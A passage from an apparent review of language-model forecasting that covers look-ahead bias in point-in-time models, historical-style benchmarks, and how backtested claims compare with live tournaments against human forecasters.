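A model should assign a higher probability to the description of an event covered in its training text. Levine and colleagues tested this on nearly 5,000 events from a *New York Times* feature. For talkie, average surprise (which is higher when the assigned probability is lower) rose after 1930, most clearly for events of the 1950s and 1960s, and then leveled off. Luo and colleagues used 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025 and found a similar rise for historical models, while surprise stayed comparatively flat for the modern Llama-3.1-8B. The comparison with a modern model matters because later events may also be described in words that old texts rarely use, which could raise surprise too.

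However, a rise in average surprise doesn't rule out particular leaks. Talkie showed the expected rise but still contained information about Roosevelt. For Liu's repaired model, accounts of events after 1840 were about 38% more surprising than accounts of earlier ones, relative to a modern model, but none of Liu's tests on the model revealed the late books that the search had found. The rise also began before 1840, because the court chronicles that supplied most of the recent text ended in 1820. A builder who wants to exclude a particular piece of knowledge, such as the result of an election, has to search the training text for it and ask the model about it directly.

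### Returns with and without the future

A series of models with yearly text cutoffs lets researchers compare forecasts from models that differ mainly in how recent their text is. Yan and colleagues did this with 61,290 daily news headlines about companies from 2014 to 2024. Each model judged whether a headline was good, bad or neutral for the share price, and the researchers measured how well its judgments predicted the next day's return. To avoid look-ahead bias, they used the model whose text ended the year before the headline. They compared this with a biased test in which the latest model judged the headlines from every year.

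The table shows the difference in next-day return, in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point), associated with a typical difference in judgment (one standard deviation). PIT is another point-in-time series, with 4 billion parameters.

| Model | Text ends the year before | Latest model for all years |
|---|---|---|
| DatedGPT, tuned to follow instructions | 28.3 | 33.0 |
| PIT, before tuning | 29.6 | 32.7 |
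| PIT, tuned to follow instructions | 5.9 | 9.7 |

For DatedGPT, access to future information added 4.7 basis points, or about 17%. Its Sharpe ratio, which divides a strategy's average return by how much the returns vary, rose from 3.20 to 3.65. ChronoGPT predicted returns poorly and showed no gain in this measure.

Yan and colleagues emphasize a much larger figure, a "lookahead premium" of 26.4 basis points, which comes from a different calculation:

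return = *β*₁ × earlier model's judgment + *β*₂ × (latest judgment − earlier judgment) + company and date effects

A positive *β*₂ means that when the two models disagree, the latest model's judgment helps to predict the return. The researchers attribute this to later knowledge, but *β*₂ could be positive even if neither model had been trained on text from after the headlines. Two equally skilled models can misread different headlines, so adding the second model's judgment usually improves the prediction. The calculation needs a baseline, such as the same regression with two models trained only on text from before the headlines.

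The simple difference of 4.7 basis points is therefore a better guide to the size of the bias, though some of it may arise because the 2024 version of DatedGPT is a better model, averaging 41.8 on a set of general tests compared with 39.4 for the 2013 version. Yan and colleagues argue against this explanation because the PIT models that predate each headline performed about equally well from 2014 on.

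Other studies found no gain of this kind. Brini reports that ChronoGPT's developers found no evidence, in the test they considered cleanest, that an extra year of text covering the test period improved returns. Brini trained yearly *encoders* (embedding models) on 412,248 earnings calls, where executives answer analysts' questions. The 2024 encoder predicted share returns no better than the encoders available at the time, over any period from a day to a quarter.

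In search, however, when each encoder's training started from the previous year's encoder, later encoders were better at finding the executive's answer to an analyst's question in old calls. Extra training on text already used to train the encoder didn't produce this gain, so it came from the later text. A point-in-time language model also gave better answers when it relied on the later encoder's search results. Later information can therefore leak into a backtest through its search tool, even if the forecasting model was trained only on earlier text.

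### Which words will the executives say?

A model trained only on old text can still be useful for narrow tasks. *NoLBERT* (2025) trained a 109-million-parameter encoder only on text from 1976 to 1995. It also left out text from before 1976, because words change meaning and a model trained on several eras may mix up their old and new meanings.

*NoLBERT Calls It* (Vatsal, November 2026) tests a version of NoLBERT on contracts from the prediction market Kalshi that pay a dollar if a company's executives say a certain word on their next earnings call. Vatsal trained NoLBERT further on calls up to 2023 and gave it each company's previous two calls. A forecasting model combined NoLBERT's output with a record of how often the word had come up before.

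On 70,231 contracts from 2025 and 2026, this forecast had a Brier score 2.7% better than one based on the record alone. Encoders trained on modern text did about equally well, so missing three decades of general text did not make NoLBERT's forecast worse. A week before the call, combining the forecast with the market price gave a Brier score 2.3% better than the price alone. By the hour of the call, adding the forecast no longer improved on the price.

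Memory can't explain these results, because the contracts are about calls after 2023. Vatsal also ran backtests on years whose calls the encoders had read. These overstated the performance of FinBERT-Calls 5.5 times as much as that of NoLBERT-Calls. FinBERT-Calls, judging by its name, builds on a modern financial encoder, so the ratio suggests that an encoder's general training can add to the look-ahead bias from the calls themselves. The ratio doesn't measure the size of either encoder's bias, and both may be tiny.

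### What a weak model's failure means

The main drawback of models built this way is that they are less capable. On MMLU, a test with four options per question, the 2024 versions of DatedGPT, ChronoGPT and PIT all scored between 23% and 25%, no better than guessing. Small models trained on ordinary text scored barely higher, so this weakness comes mostly from small size and limited training. Small point-in-time models also scored near chance on the economic facts in FinDendro.

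Builders of historical models also can't get more text from the past just by waiting. Levine and colleagues trained a "modern twin" of talkie with the same design and amount of computing, but on web pages. Talkie did worse than its twin on tests of knowledge, though removing questions that made no sense in 1930 closed about half of the gap. The researchers suspect that scanning errors and the different mix of subjects explain much of the rest.

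A failed forecast from a small point-in-time model is hard to interpret. Suppose a small model trained on text up to 2007 gives a banking crisis in 2008 a 2% chance. The warning signs may have been missing from its text, or the model may have failed to connect them. A current flagship model trained on the same text might have given 20%, but nobody has trained one. A successful forecast is more informative, provided the builders can rule out luck and leaks of later text. Small point-in-time models are also useful as controls that can't have seen the outcomes, as in the growth forecasts of Arunkumar and colleagues.

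Larger models may narrow the gap. In April 2026, Levine and colleagues estimated that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. Such a model would still be far behind the leading models of late 2026.

### Real and simulated knowledge of a period

The alternative is to ask a strong modern model to write as if it were living in the past. In September 2026, Underwood, Qiu and colleagues published *Chronologic*, a benchmark they used to compare the two approaches. Its 866 questions draw on 187 English-language texts from 1831 to 1930, including diaries, textbooks, trial records and novels. Each question specifies a setting, such as an American encyclopedia of 1897 or a religious magazine of 1903.

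The model has to supply a missing phrase or sentence in 359 questions and write a short passage or a line of dialogue in another 273. A further 172 test knowledge and reasoning, for example with a problem from an 1895 engineering textbook. Nobody at the time could have answered the remaining 62.

One scoring method compares the probabilities that a model assigns to ready-made answers. The model gets a question right if it assigns a higher probability to the authentic answer than to several false ones, which may be wrong in substance or style. The method requires access to the model's probabilities, so the researchers used it only for open models.

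| Model, scored by likelihood | Missing passages | Short writing tasks | Knowledge and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| talkie-1930 | 39.5% | 24.9% | 44.0% |
| talkie's modern twin | 18.2% | 13.6% | 34.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 10.8% | 8.8% | 38.0% |

Talkie leads in every column, even against a model more than five times its size. Modern models can do worse than guessing here because they assign a higher probability to a false answer in modern prose than to an authentic one in the prose of 1870. The twin is the fairest comparison, since it differs from talkie mainly in its training text. However, talkie's lead over the twin in the overall Brier score is small, at 0.157 to 0.163.

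The other way is to let the model write its own answer. For 520 of the questions, a judge (Claude Sonnet 4.6) compares this answer with the authentic one, both unlabeled, and the model passes if the judge rates its answer at least as good. For the other 346, including all the writing tasks, a newer Claude model compares the answer with several authentic and false ones and gives partial credit on a scale where an average authentic answer gets 90 out of 100. Another program estimates when the prose was written, and "period style" in the next table measures how well its estimates for the model's prose match its estimates for real texts of the intended date.

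| Model, writing freely | Missing passages | Writing tasks | Knowledge and reasoning | Period style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie-1930, tuned for conversation | 6.3 | 32.9 | 22.6 | 87.7 |
| GPT-4o | 35.0 | 26.0 | 65.0 | 19.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 85.7 | 66.6 | 94.4 | 94.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.0 | 71.4 | 96.1 | 99.3 |

Here the commercial models are far ahead. Having memorized the books probably doesn't explain their lead. Underwood and colleagues blanked out obscure names in 60 passages from their sources, and four modern models filled in none of them correctly. Talkie seems to have trouble following the instructions, and likelihood scoring requires much less instruction-following.

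The two methods measure different abilities. Likelihood scoring tests whether a model's expectations resemble those of the period's writers. Free writing requires only one suitable answer, and the model may reason at length about what would sound right before writing it. Expectations matter more for a backtest, because a forecast is a probability.

### Why a period voice doesn't prove ignorance

GPT-6 Astra, whose training data runs to 2026, matched the style of a given date better than talkie did. A model can therefore write like someone from 1884 while knowing what happened in 1914. Talkie lacks most of this later knowledge, but it matched the style less well because its training doesn't require it to distinguish the 1850s from the 1920s.

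An answer written in a period voice can still show hindsight. One task was to answer, as a US Army engineer would have in 1861, whether rifled coastal guns would replace smooth-bore ones. GPT-4o replied that both would coexist "until rifled technology matures further". An engineer in 1861 could have said so, but the phrase assumes an outcome that was still uncertain. The answer scored 16 out of 100. The researchers had told the judge to look for excessive confidence about the future of rifled guns, so this phrase probably counted against the answer, though the judge gave no reasons.

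Better models will make fewer such slips. Underwood and colleagues suggest that the first convincing historical chatbots may come from models that reflect on the difference between past and present, rather than from models kept ignorant of the present. That would suit a history lesson, but in a backtest it would only make later knowledge harder to spot, since the model could leave out the revealing phrase and still give rifled guns a 95% chance.

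### Questions with no answer at the time

One of the 62 unanswerable questions asks for the main advantage of the ferrite rod antenna, from the point of view of a 1924 radio textbook. Such antennas didn't exist until the 1940s, so the correct answer is "insufficient information", which the prompt allows as a reply.

Underwood and colleagues count these questions under knowledge and reasoning, where they make up 62 of 234 questions, and don't report a separate score for them. If each question is worth one point, GPT-6 Astra lost about 9 points in that category. Even if it lost all of those points on the unanswerable questions, it scored at least 85% on them. For talkie, the same calculation only narrows the score to between 0% and 85%.

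A modern model could score well here without being able to forget, because the question names the antenna and the model can check its date, as older models did with the TikTok ban in India. A model that has never heard of the antenna can't make this check and may invent an advantage, so it may score lower than the modern model on a test of what people didn't know. When Yan and colleagues asked the 2024 version of DatedGPT about Claude Code, a product released in 2025, it made up an answer.

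### Could a model from 1911 find general relativity?

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed training an AI system only on knowledge up to 1911 and seeing whether it could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. According to The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*, Hassabis said that a system able to do this would be artificial general intelligence (AGI).

The test is appealing because more data alone would probably not have produced the theory. Zahavy (2026), also at Google DeepMind, argues in *LLMs can't jump* that Einstein had few observations to work from and needed a new hypothesis. Zahavy says current language models are good at finding patterns and increasingly good at formal proof, but lack a mechanism for forming such hypotheses.

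Existing historical models are too weak for a serious attempt at rediscovering general relativity. GPT-1900, a model with 3.3 billion parameters trained on text from before 1900, answered 37% of a set of easy school science questions correctly. TypewriterLM answered 43% and talkie 56%, compared with 77% for Qwen3-4B, a small modern model. If one of the historical models failed to find general relativity, that would not show whether the physics of 1911 was enough to find it.

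Levine and colleagues tried a much easier version, in which talkie and related models had to write programs in Python, a language created decades after their training text ends. The prompt included a few example programs, and each model had 100 attempts at each problem. The models solved some problems, but only with one-line programs or small changes to an example. In the most impressive case, the model was given a function that encodes a message by shifting its letters, and it wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus. This suggests some grasp of inverse operations, but nearly all of the answer was already in the prompt.

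An examiner could also unintentionally leak part of general relativity through the choice of questions. By 1911 Einstein had published the idea that gravity and acceleration are locally equivalent, and astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit drifts slightly more than Newton's theory allows. Both facts belong in the training text. But if the prompt mentions them together and asks about the geometry of space, the examiner has picked the two clues that mattered from hundreds of open problems in physics. The prompt would leak this information even if the training text contained nothing written after the cutoff date.

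The dates of the training text would also need careful checking. Luo and colleagues report that library catalogs can list a whole series under the year it began, so a physics journal's 1916 volumes might enter the training text dated 1890, the year the journal was founded. Hindsight can also affect how the answers are judged. If a model writes 100 speculations about gravity, an examiner who knows Einstein's theory can pick the one that sounds most like it.

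A fairer test would give the model a broad list of problems that physicists were discussing in 1911, including those that led nowhere, and let it choose which to work on. The examiners could then require equations that yield the extra drift in Mercury's orbit. These would be much harder to interpret generously than a sentence about curved space.

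## How backtested claims compare with live forecasting

In 2024, several papers reported that language models forecast about as well as people. The two best known relied on backtests. Live tests have since collected forecasts from models and people before the outcomes existed, and their results can be compared with the earlier claims.

### The claims of 2024

Danny Halawi and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, published *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* in February 2024. Their system searched for news articles on a question, summarized the relevant ones, and averaged several forecasts from GPT-4 and a version of GPT-4 further trained on its own most successful forecasts. The 914 test questions came from five forecasting sites and all opened in June 2023 or later, after the models' stated training cutoffs. The system could read only articles dated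 before the forecast.

The system's average Brier score was 0.179 and the crowd's was 0.149, so "approaching" was fair. Some questions in this set could have resolved early in only one way, which might have improved the system's score by about 0.01. Correcting for this would leave it only slightly further behind the crowd.

The Center for AI Safety, a research organization in San Francisco, went further that September. In *LLMs Are Superhuman Forecasters*, Long Phan and colleagues gave GPT-4o a search engine and a detailed prompt. On 177 Metaculus questions, it picked the right side 87.7% of the time, compared with 87.0% for the crowd, a difference of about one question. Accuracy is a poor measure of a forecaster because it treats probabilities of 0.55 and 0.95 as the same answer.

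The safeguards were a stated cutoff of October 2023, a date limit on the search, and a filter that, according to Paleka and colleagues, discarded articles that obviously contained later information. Critics objected to all three within days. Halawi pointed out that GPT-4o had information about Mike Johnson's election as speaker of the US House of Representatives, which happened in late October 2023, and that one of the test questions was about this.

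Halawi then ran the published code on 324 new questions, all opened after November 2023. The system scored 0.195, clearly worse than the crowd's 0.141. This was one person's quick check, and some readers wanted a second opinion before trusting it. But it was also a backtest with the same leaky search, so any leaks would have tended to improve the system's score.

A third claim comes from *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (2024), in which Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues collected forecasts from 12 models while the questions were still open, so no outcome could leak. The models' average forecast did about as well as a human crowd's, but the comparison covered only 31 questions.

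### Copying the crowd

Even if a backtest has no leaks, its score may be a bad guide to live performance, because the model may have found other people's forecasts. For example, people on the prediction market Manifold had been betting since May 2023 on whether an AI would win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, and explaining their reasons. A model that repeats the market's probability will match the market. Paleka and colleagues call such comparisons between models and crowds circular.

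Copying a market price isn't leakage, since the price was public on the forecast date. But the model's score then depends on other people's forecasts, and when a company asks about its own suppliers, the model has no market price to copy.

ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs, shows how much this can matter. Its prompts for questions taken from prediction markets can include the market's recent price, and the institute runs its own simple models with and without that price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an analysis by a pseudonymous author, compares the results. ForecastBench reports an index, which is 100 × (1 − √Brier score) after an adjustment for difficulty. The last column of the table converts the index back to a Brier score.

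| Forecast on market questions | Index | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 50.0 | 0.25 |
| Simple models without the price | 51.5 | 0.24 |
| Simple models with the price | 68.1 | 0.10 |
| The price itself, copied unchanged | 70.9 | 0.08 |

These models forecast barely better than uninformed guessing unless they were given the market price. Having the price made them look like good forecasters, but they would have done even better by just copying it.

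Stronger systems may rely on prices too. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* notes that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices in its prompts. It also describes a *Financial Times* backtest on US interest rate decisions, in which an AI system matched the market and wrote that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in this argument. The human forecasters on ForecastBench also saw the prices, and one wrote that the current market price of 36% seemed about right.

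A close match with the market price doesn't prove copying, since two good forecasters will often agree. Paleka and colleagues suggest avoiding this problem by giving every system the market price and scoring only how much each one improves on that price.

### Betting on one election

The other problem is that many questions can depend on a single event. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a backtest dated September 2024 with questions about US politics and economics in 2025. Most of the answers depend partly on who wins the presidential election that November.

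Say the election is a 50/50 call and there are 100 questions. For 40 of them, the event has a 90% chance if the Republicans win and a 10% chance if the Democrats do. An honest forecaster averages the two and answers 0.5, which scores 0.25 whoever wins. A gambler assumes a Republican victory and answers 0.9. If that is right, the gambler's expected score on these questions is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09. If it is wrong, the score is 0.1 × 0.01 + 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.73. Suppose both forecasters average 0.15 on the other 60 questions. Over all 100, they can expect these scores:

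| Forecaster | Republicans win | Democrats win | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Gambler | 0.13 | 0.38 | 0.25 |

The gambler is a much worse forecaster but has an even chance of finishing well ahead. If a benchmark tests ten systems and two of them gamble, one on each party, a gambler comes first whichever party wins. Anyone who picks that system because it scored 0.13 should expect it to score about 0.25 in another such event. Its undeserved lead of 0.06 is about as large as the biggest effect Zhang and Stadie produced by planting outcomes in a model's training text.

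Adding more questions about 2025 doesn't help, because their answers still depend on the same election. Paleka and colleagues recommend using several test periods, each with a different forecast date, so that no single event is undecided in all of them. A gambler who guesses the outcomes of three independent 50/50 events gets all three right only one time in eight.

People do gamble like this. The winner of a 2022 forecasting contest said afterwards that they had chosen their answers to maximize their chance of winning. It is unclear whether models do this, and Paleka and colleagues doubt that current models are consistent enough to do so. The same effect can also arise unintentionally. A researcher who tries 50 prompts on the same past year and keeps the best may have kept the one that made the model most optimistic about the eventual winner. Live tests have this problem too, although each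 attempt takes a season.

### ForecastBench: forecasts first, outcomes later

ForecastBench collects its forecasts before anyone can know the answers. Each round has 500 questions. Half come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and a program generates the other half from templates about data series such as share prices. Most of these generated questions are about whether a number will be higher on a later date. The organizers fix the questions ten days before the forecasts are due, and a new system appears on the main leaderboard 50 days after it enters.

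In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier tournaments. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, was the first named system to rank above them on the market questions. By October, superforecasters scored 68.9 on the index and the best AI systems 68.8, according to Harford's *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (2026). Ordinary people scored 62.8, and language models without special tuning scored a little over 61. A forecaster who gave every true outcome a probability of 68.9% would score 68.9, so even the best of these scores are far from perfect.

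Comparisons between AI systems and superforecasters are weaker than comparisons among AI systems. The 39 superforecasters made their forecasts once, in July 2024, and the institute adjusts for the different questions that AI systems have answered since. It concedes that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment adds that superforecasters normally work in teams and update their forecasts, which these 39 mostly didn't do. Dominus found that the superforecasters' index score on market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts had not changed, because newer questions had made the whole pool harder.

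Dominus also compared 527 entries with the market price. Of these, 442 did significantly worse, and none did significantly better after correction for the number of entries tested. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest, with Brier scores 0.022 and 0.017 better than the market's.

Dominus describes the 442 entries as losing to the price in their prompts, but the calculation uses the price on the day the forecasts were due, which was ten days newer and about 0.008 Brier points better. An entry that copied the price in its prompt exactly would therefore do slightly worse than the newer price, and with enough questions it could be counted as losing. Against the price in the prompts, 204 of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, or three quarters, still did no better than copying.

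### Professionals against bots on Metaculus

Metaculus runs a series of live tournaments called FutureEval, which are designed to limit copying by bots. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) covers the spring 2026 season, in which Metaculus released a new question to the bots every two hours and closed it after an hour and a half. Ten professional forecasters answered a random third of the questions in private, so the bots couldn't see their answers. Metaculus then compared the professionals' combined forecast with that of the ten best bots. It picked those bots by their results on the other questions, to keep luck in the selection from inflating the bot team's score.

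For a yes-or-no question, the comparison uses the probability *p* that each team gave to what actually happened:

head-to-head score = 100 × ln(*p* of the bots / *p* of the professionals)

If the bots gave an event a 60% chance, the professionals gave it 75%, and it happens, the score is 100 × ln(0.8), or about −22. A score of zero means a tie. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, December 2026) gives the average scores for every season with a professional team.

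| Season | Bots' average score | Professionals significantly ahead? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

An average of −0.26 is tiny, equivalent to the bots always saying 74.8% where the professionals said 75%. If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 94% of the time.

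This applies to a selected team of bots, though. The average of all 274 bots scored −12.1. When Wilson ranked people and bots individually, professionals took the first four places and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten a season earlier.

People and bots compete against each other in the Metaculus Cup. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reported that in spring 2026 humans came first and second and a bot from the company Preseen came third. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reported that on August 20, during the summer contest, bots held five of the top ten places, including first. De Neufville works with Preseen and had argued a year earlier that models couldn't compete with the best people. AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026) reported that AI systems finished first and second in September, the first time an AI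 had won. A Cup has only about 50 questions, so luck plays a large part in who wins. The FutureEval averages are better evidence, and they are consistent with the Cup results.

The claim of superhuman forecasting was premature in 2024, when professionals clearly beat the bots. A weaker claim, that systems match top human forecasters on short-term questions, looks about right in late 2026 because the systems have improved. A flaw in a backtest is a reason to distrust the score, but it doesn't show what the score would have been without the flaw. Even in Halawi's retest, the system scored 0.195, roughly halfway between the crowd's score and the 0.25 that a constant forecast of 50% would get.

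### The same system in both kinds of test

The most useful evidence would compare one system's scores in a backtest and a live test on similar questions. Such comparisons are hard to find. Zhang and Stadie came closest by comparing GPT-5.5's backtested forecasts with live forecasts from related models, and they found signs of leakage.

The same basic model sometimes appears in both kinds of test, with different tools. GPT-4o tied with the Metaculus crowd in the Center for AI Safety's backtest. In the quarter the paper came out, a plain GPT-4o bot finished fourth among the bots on Metaculus, and the bot team lost to the professionals by 11.3 points. These results are consistent with the backtest having overstated the model's forecasting ability. But professionals are tougher opponents than the crowd, and a head-to-head score can't be compared directly with the backtest's 87.7% accuracy.

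Results for Claude Sonnet 4.5 point in the other direction. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, tested it and three other Claude models on Polymarket questions, without search or background information. On questions that resolved from the end of June 2025 onward, the four models scored between 0.183 and 0.192. Always answering with the share of questions that resolved yes would have scored about 0.216. The researchers conclude that leading models barely beat this base rate.

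They treat these questions as falling after every Claude model's cutoff, but according to their own list, this is true only for Opus 4.1. The other three models have cutoffs from July 2025 to January 2026, so their training data may have included some of the answers. That doesn't seem to have helped them, since Opus 4.1 scored best.

In live forecasting in spring 2026, a bot built on Sonnet 4.5 came second among the 65 bots that Metaculus ran itself. It had news articles to read and more time to reason than in the backtest, which measured what the model could do from memory alone. That is a fair thing to measure, but no one would use the model that way to forecast.

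The raw scores can't be compared either, because they depend so much on the questions. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster who knows only that each event has a 5% chance scores 0.0475, but has no more insight than someone who answers 50% on coin tosses. Each score needs to be compared with a reference on the same questions, such as the market price.

A cleaner experiment would be easy to set up with an open model. A researcher could save the model's live forecasts, wait for the outcomes, and then run the same weights on the same questions as a backtest with date-limited search. Because the weights would be unchanged, any improvement beyond the usual variation between runs would have to come from the search. Repeating the backtest with the developer's next model would show roughly how much newer training adds, though some of that gain would be real skill rather than knowledge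 of the outcomes.

### What live tests can't offer

Live results come slowly. Forecasting Research Institute researchers publish a preliminary ranking about ten days after a system enters, but it covers only the template questions. FutureEval's summer season covered questions from May to August 2026, and the results came out on December 1.

Long-range forecasts are harder to evaluate. Scoring a five-year forecast takes five years, and by then nobody will be using the model that made it. Live tournaments therefore consist mostly of questions about the next few weeks or months, and the parity observed in them applies to forecasts of that length. Backtests could in principle cover longer periods, but only with older, weaker models.

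The number of events also limits precision. In spring 2026 the professionals and the bots answered the same 99 questions, and the 95% confidence interval for the average difference between them ran from −4.9 to +2.4. To narrow the interval to one point either side of the average, Metaculus would need about 13 times as many questions, or nearly 1,300, each answered by ten professionals. This assumes that the questions are independent. If one war or election affects 200 of them, the true uncertainty is larger than calculated.

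History also happens only once. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, explains that this makes conditional questions particularly difficult, such as how an election result would affect the stock market, because only one party wins. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that AI systems were significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. The institute is now experimenting with Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what happens as often as they like, though the game is much simpler than the real world.

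Parity with people is also a poor guide to performance on events that everyone misjudges. In Alexander's example, top human and AI forecasters in summer 2026 gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of open questions in mathematics, by the end of the year. AI solved one by November. If a team of professionals and a team of bots had both forecast 5% on that question, they would have tied with a head-to-head score of zero.
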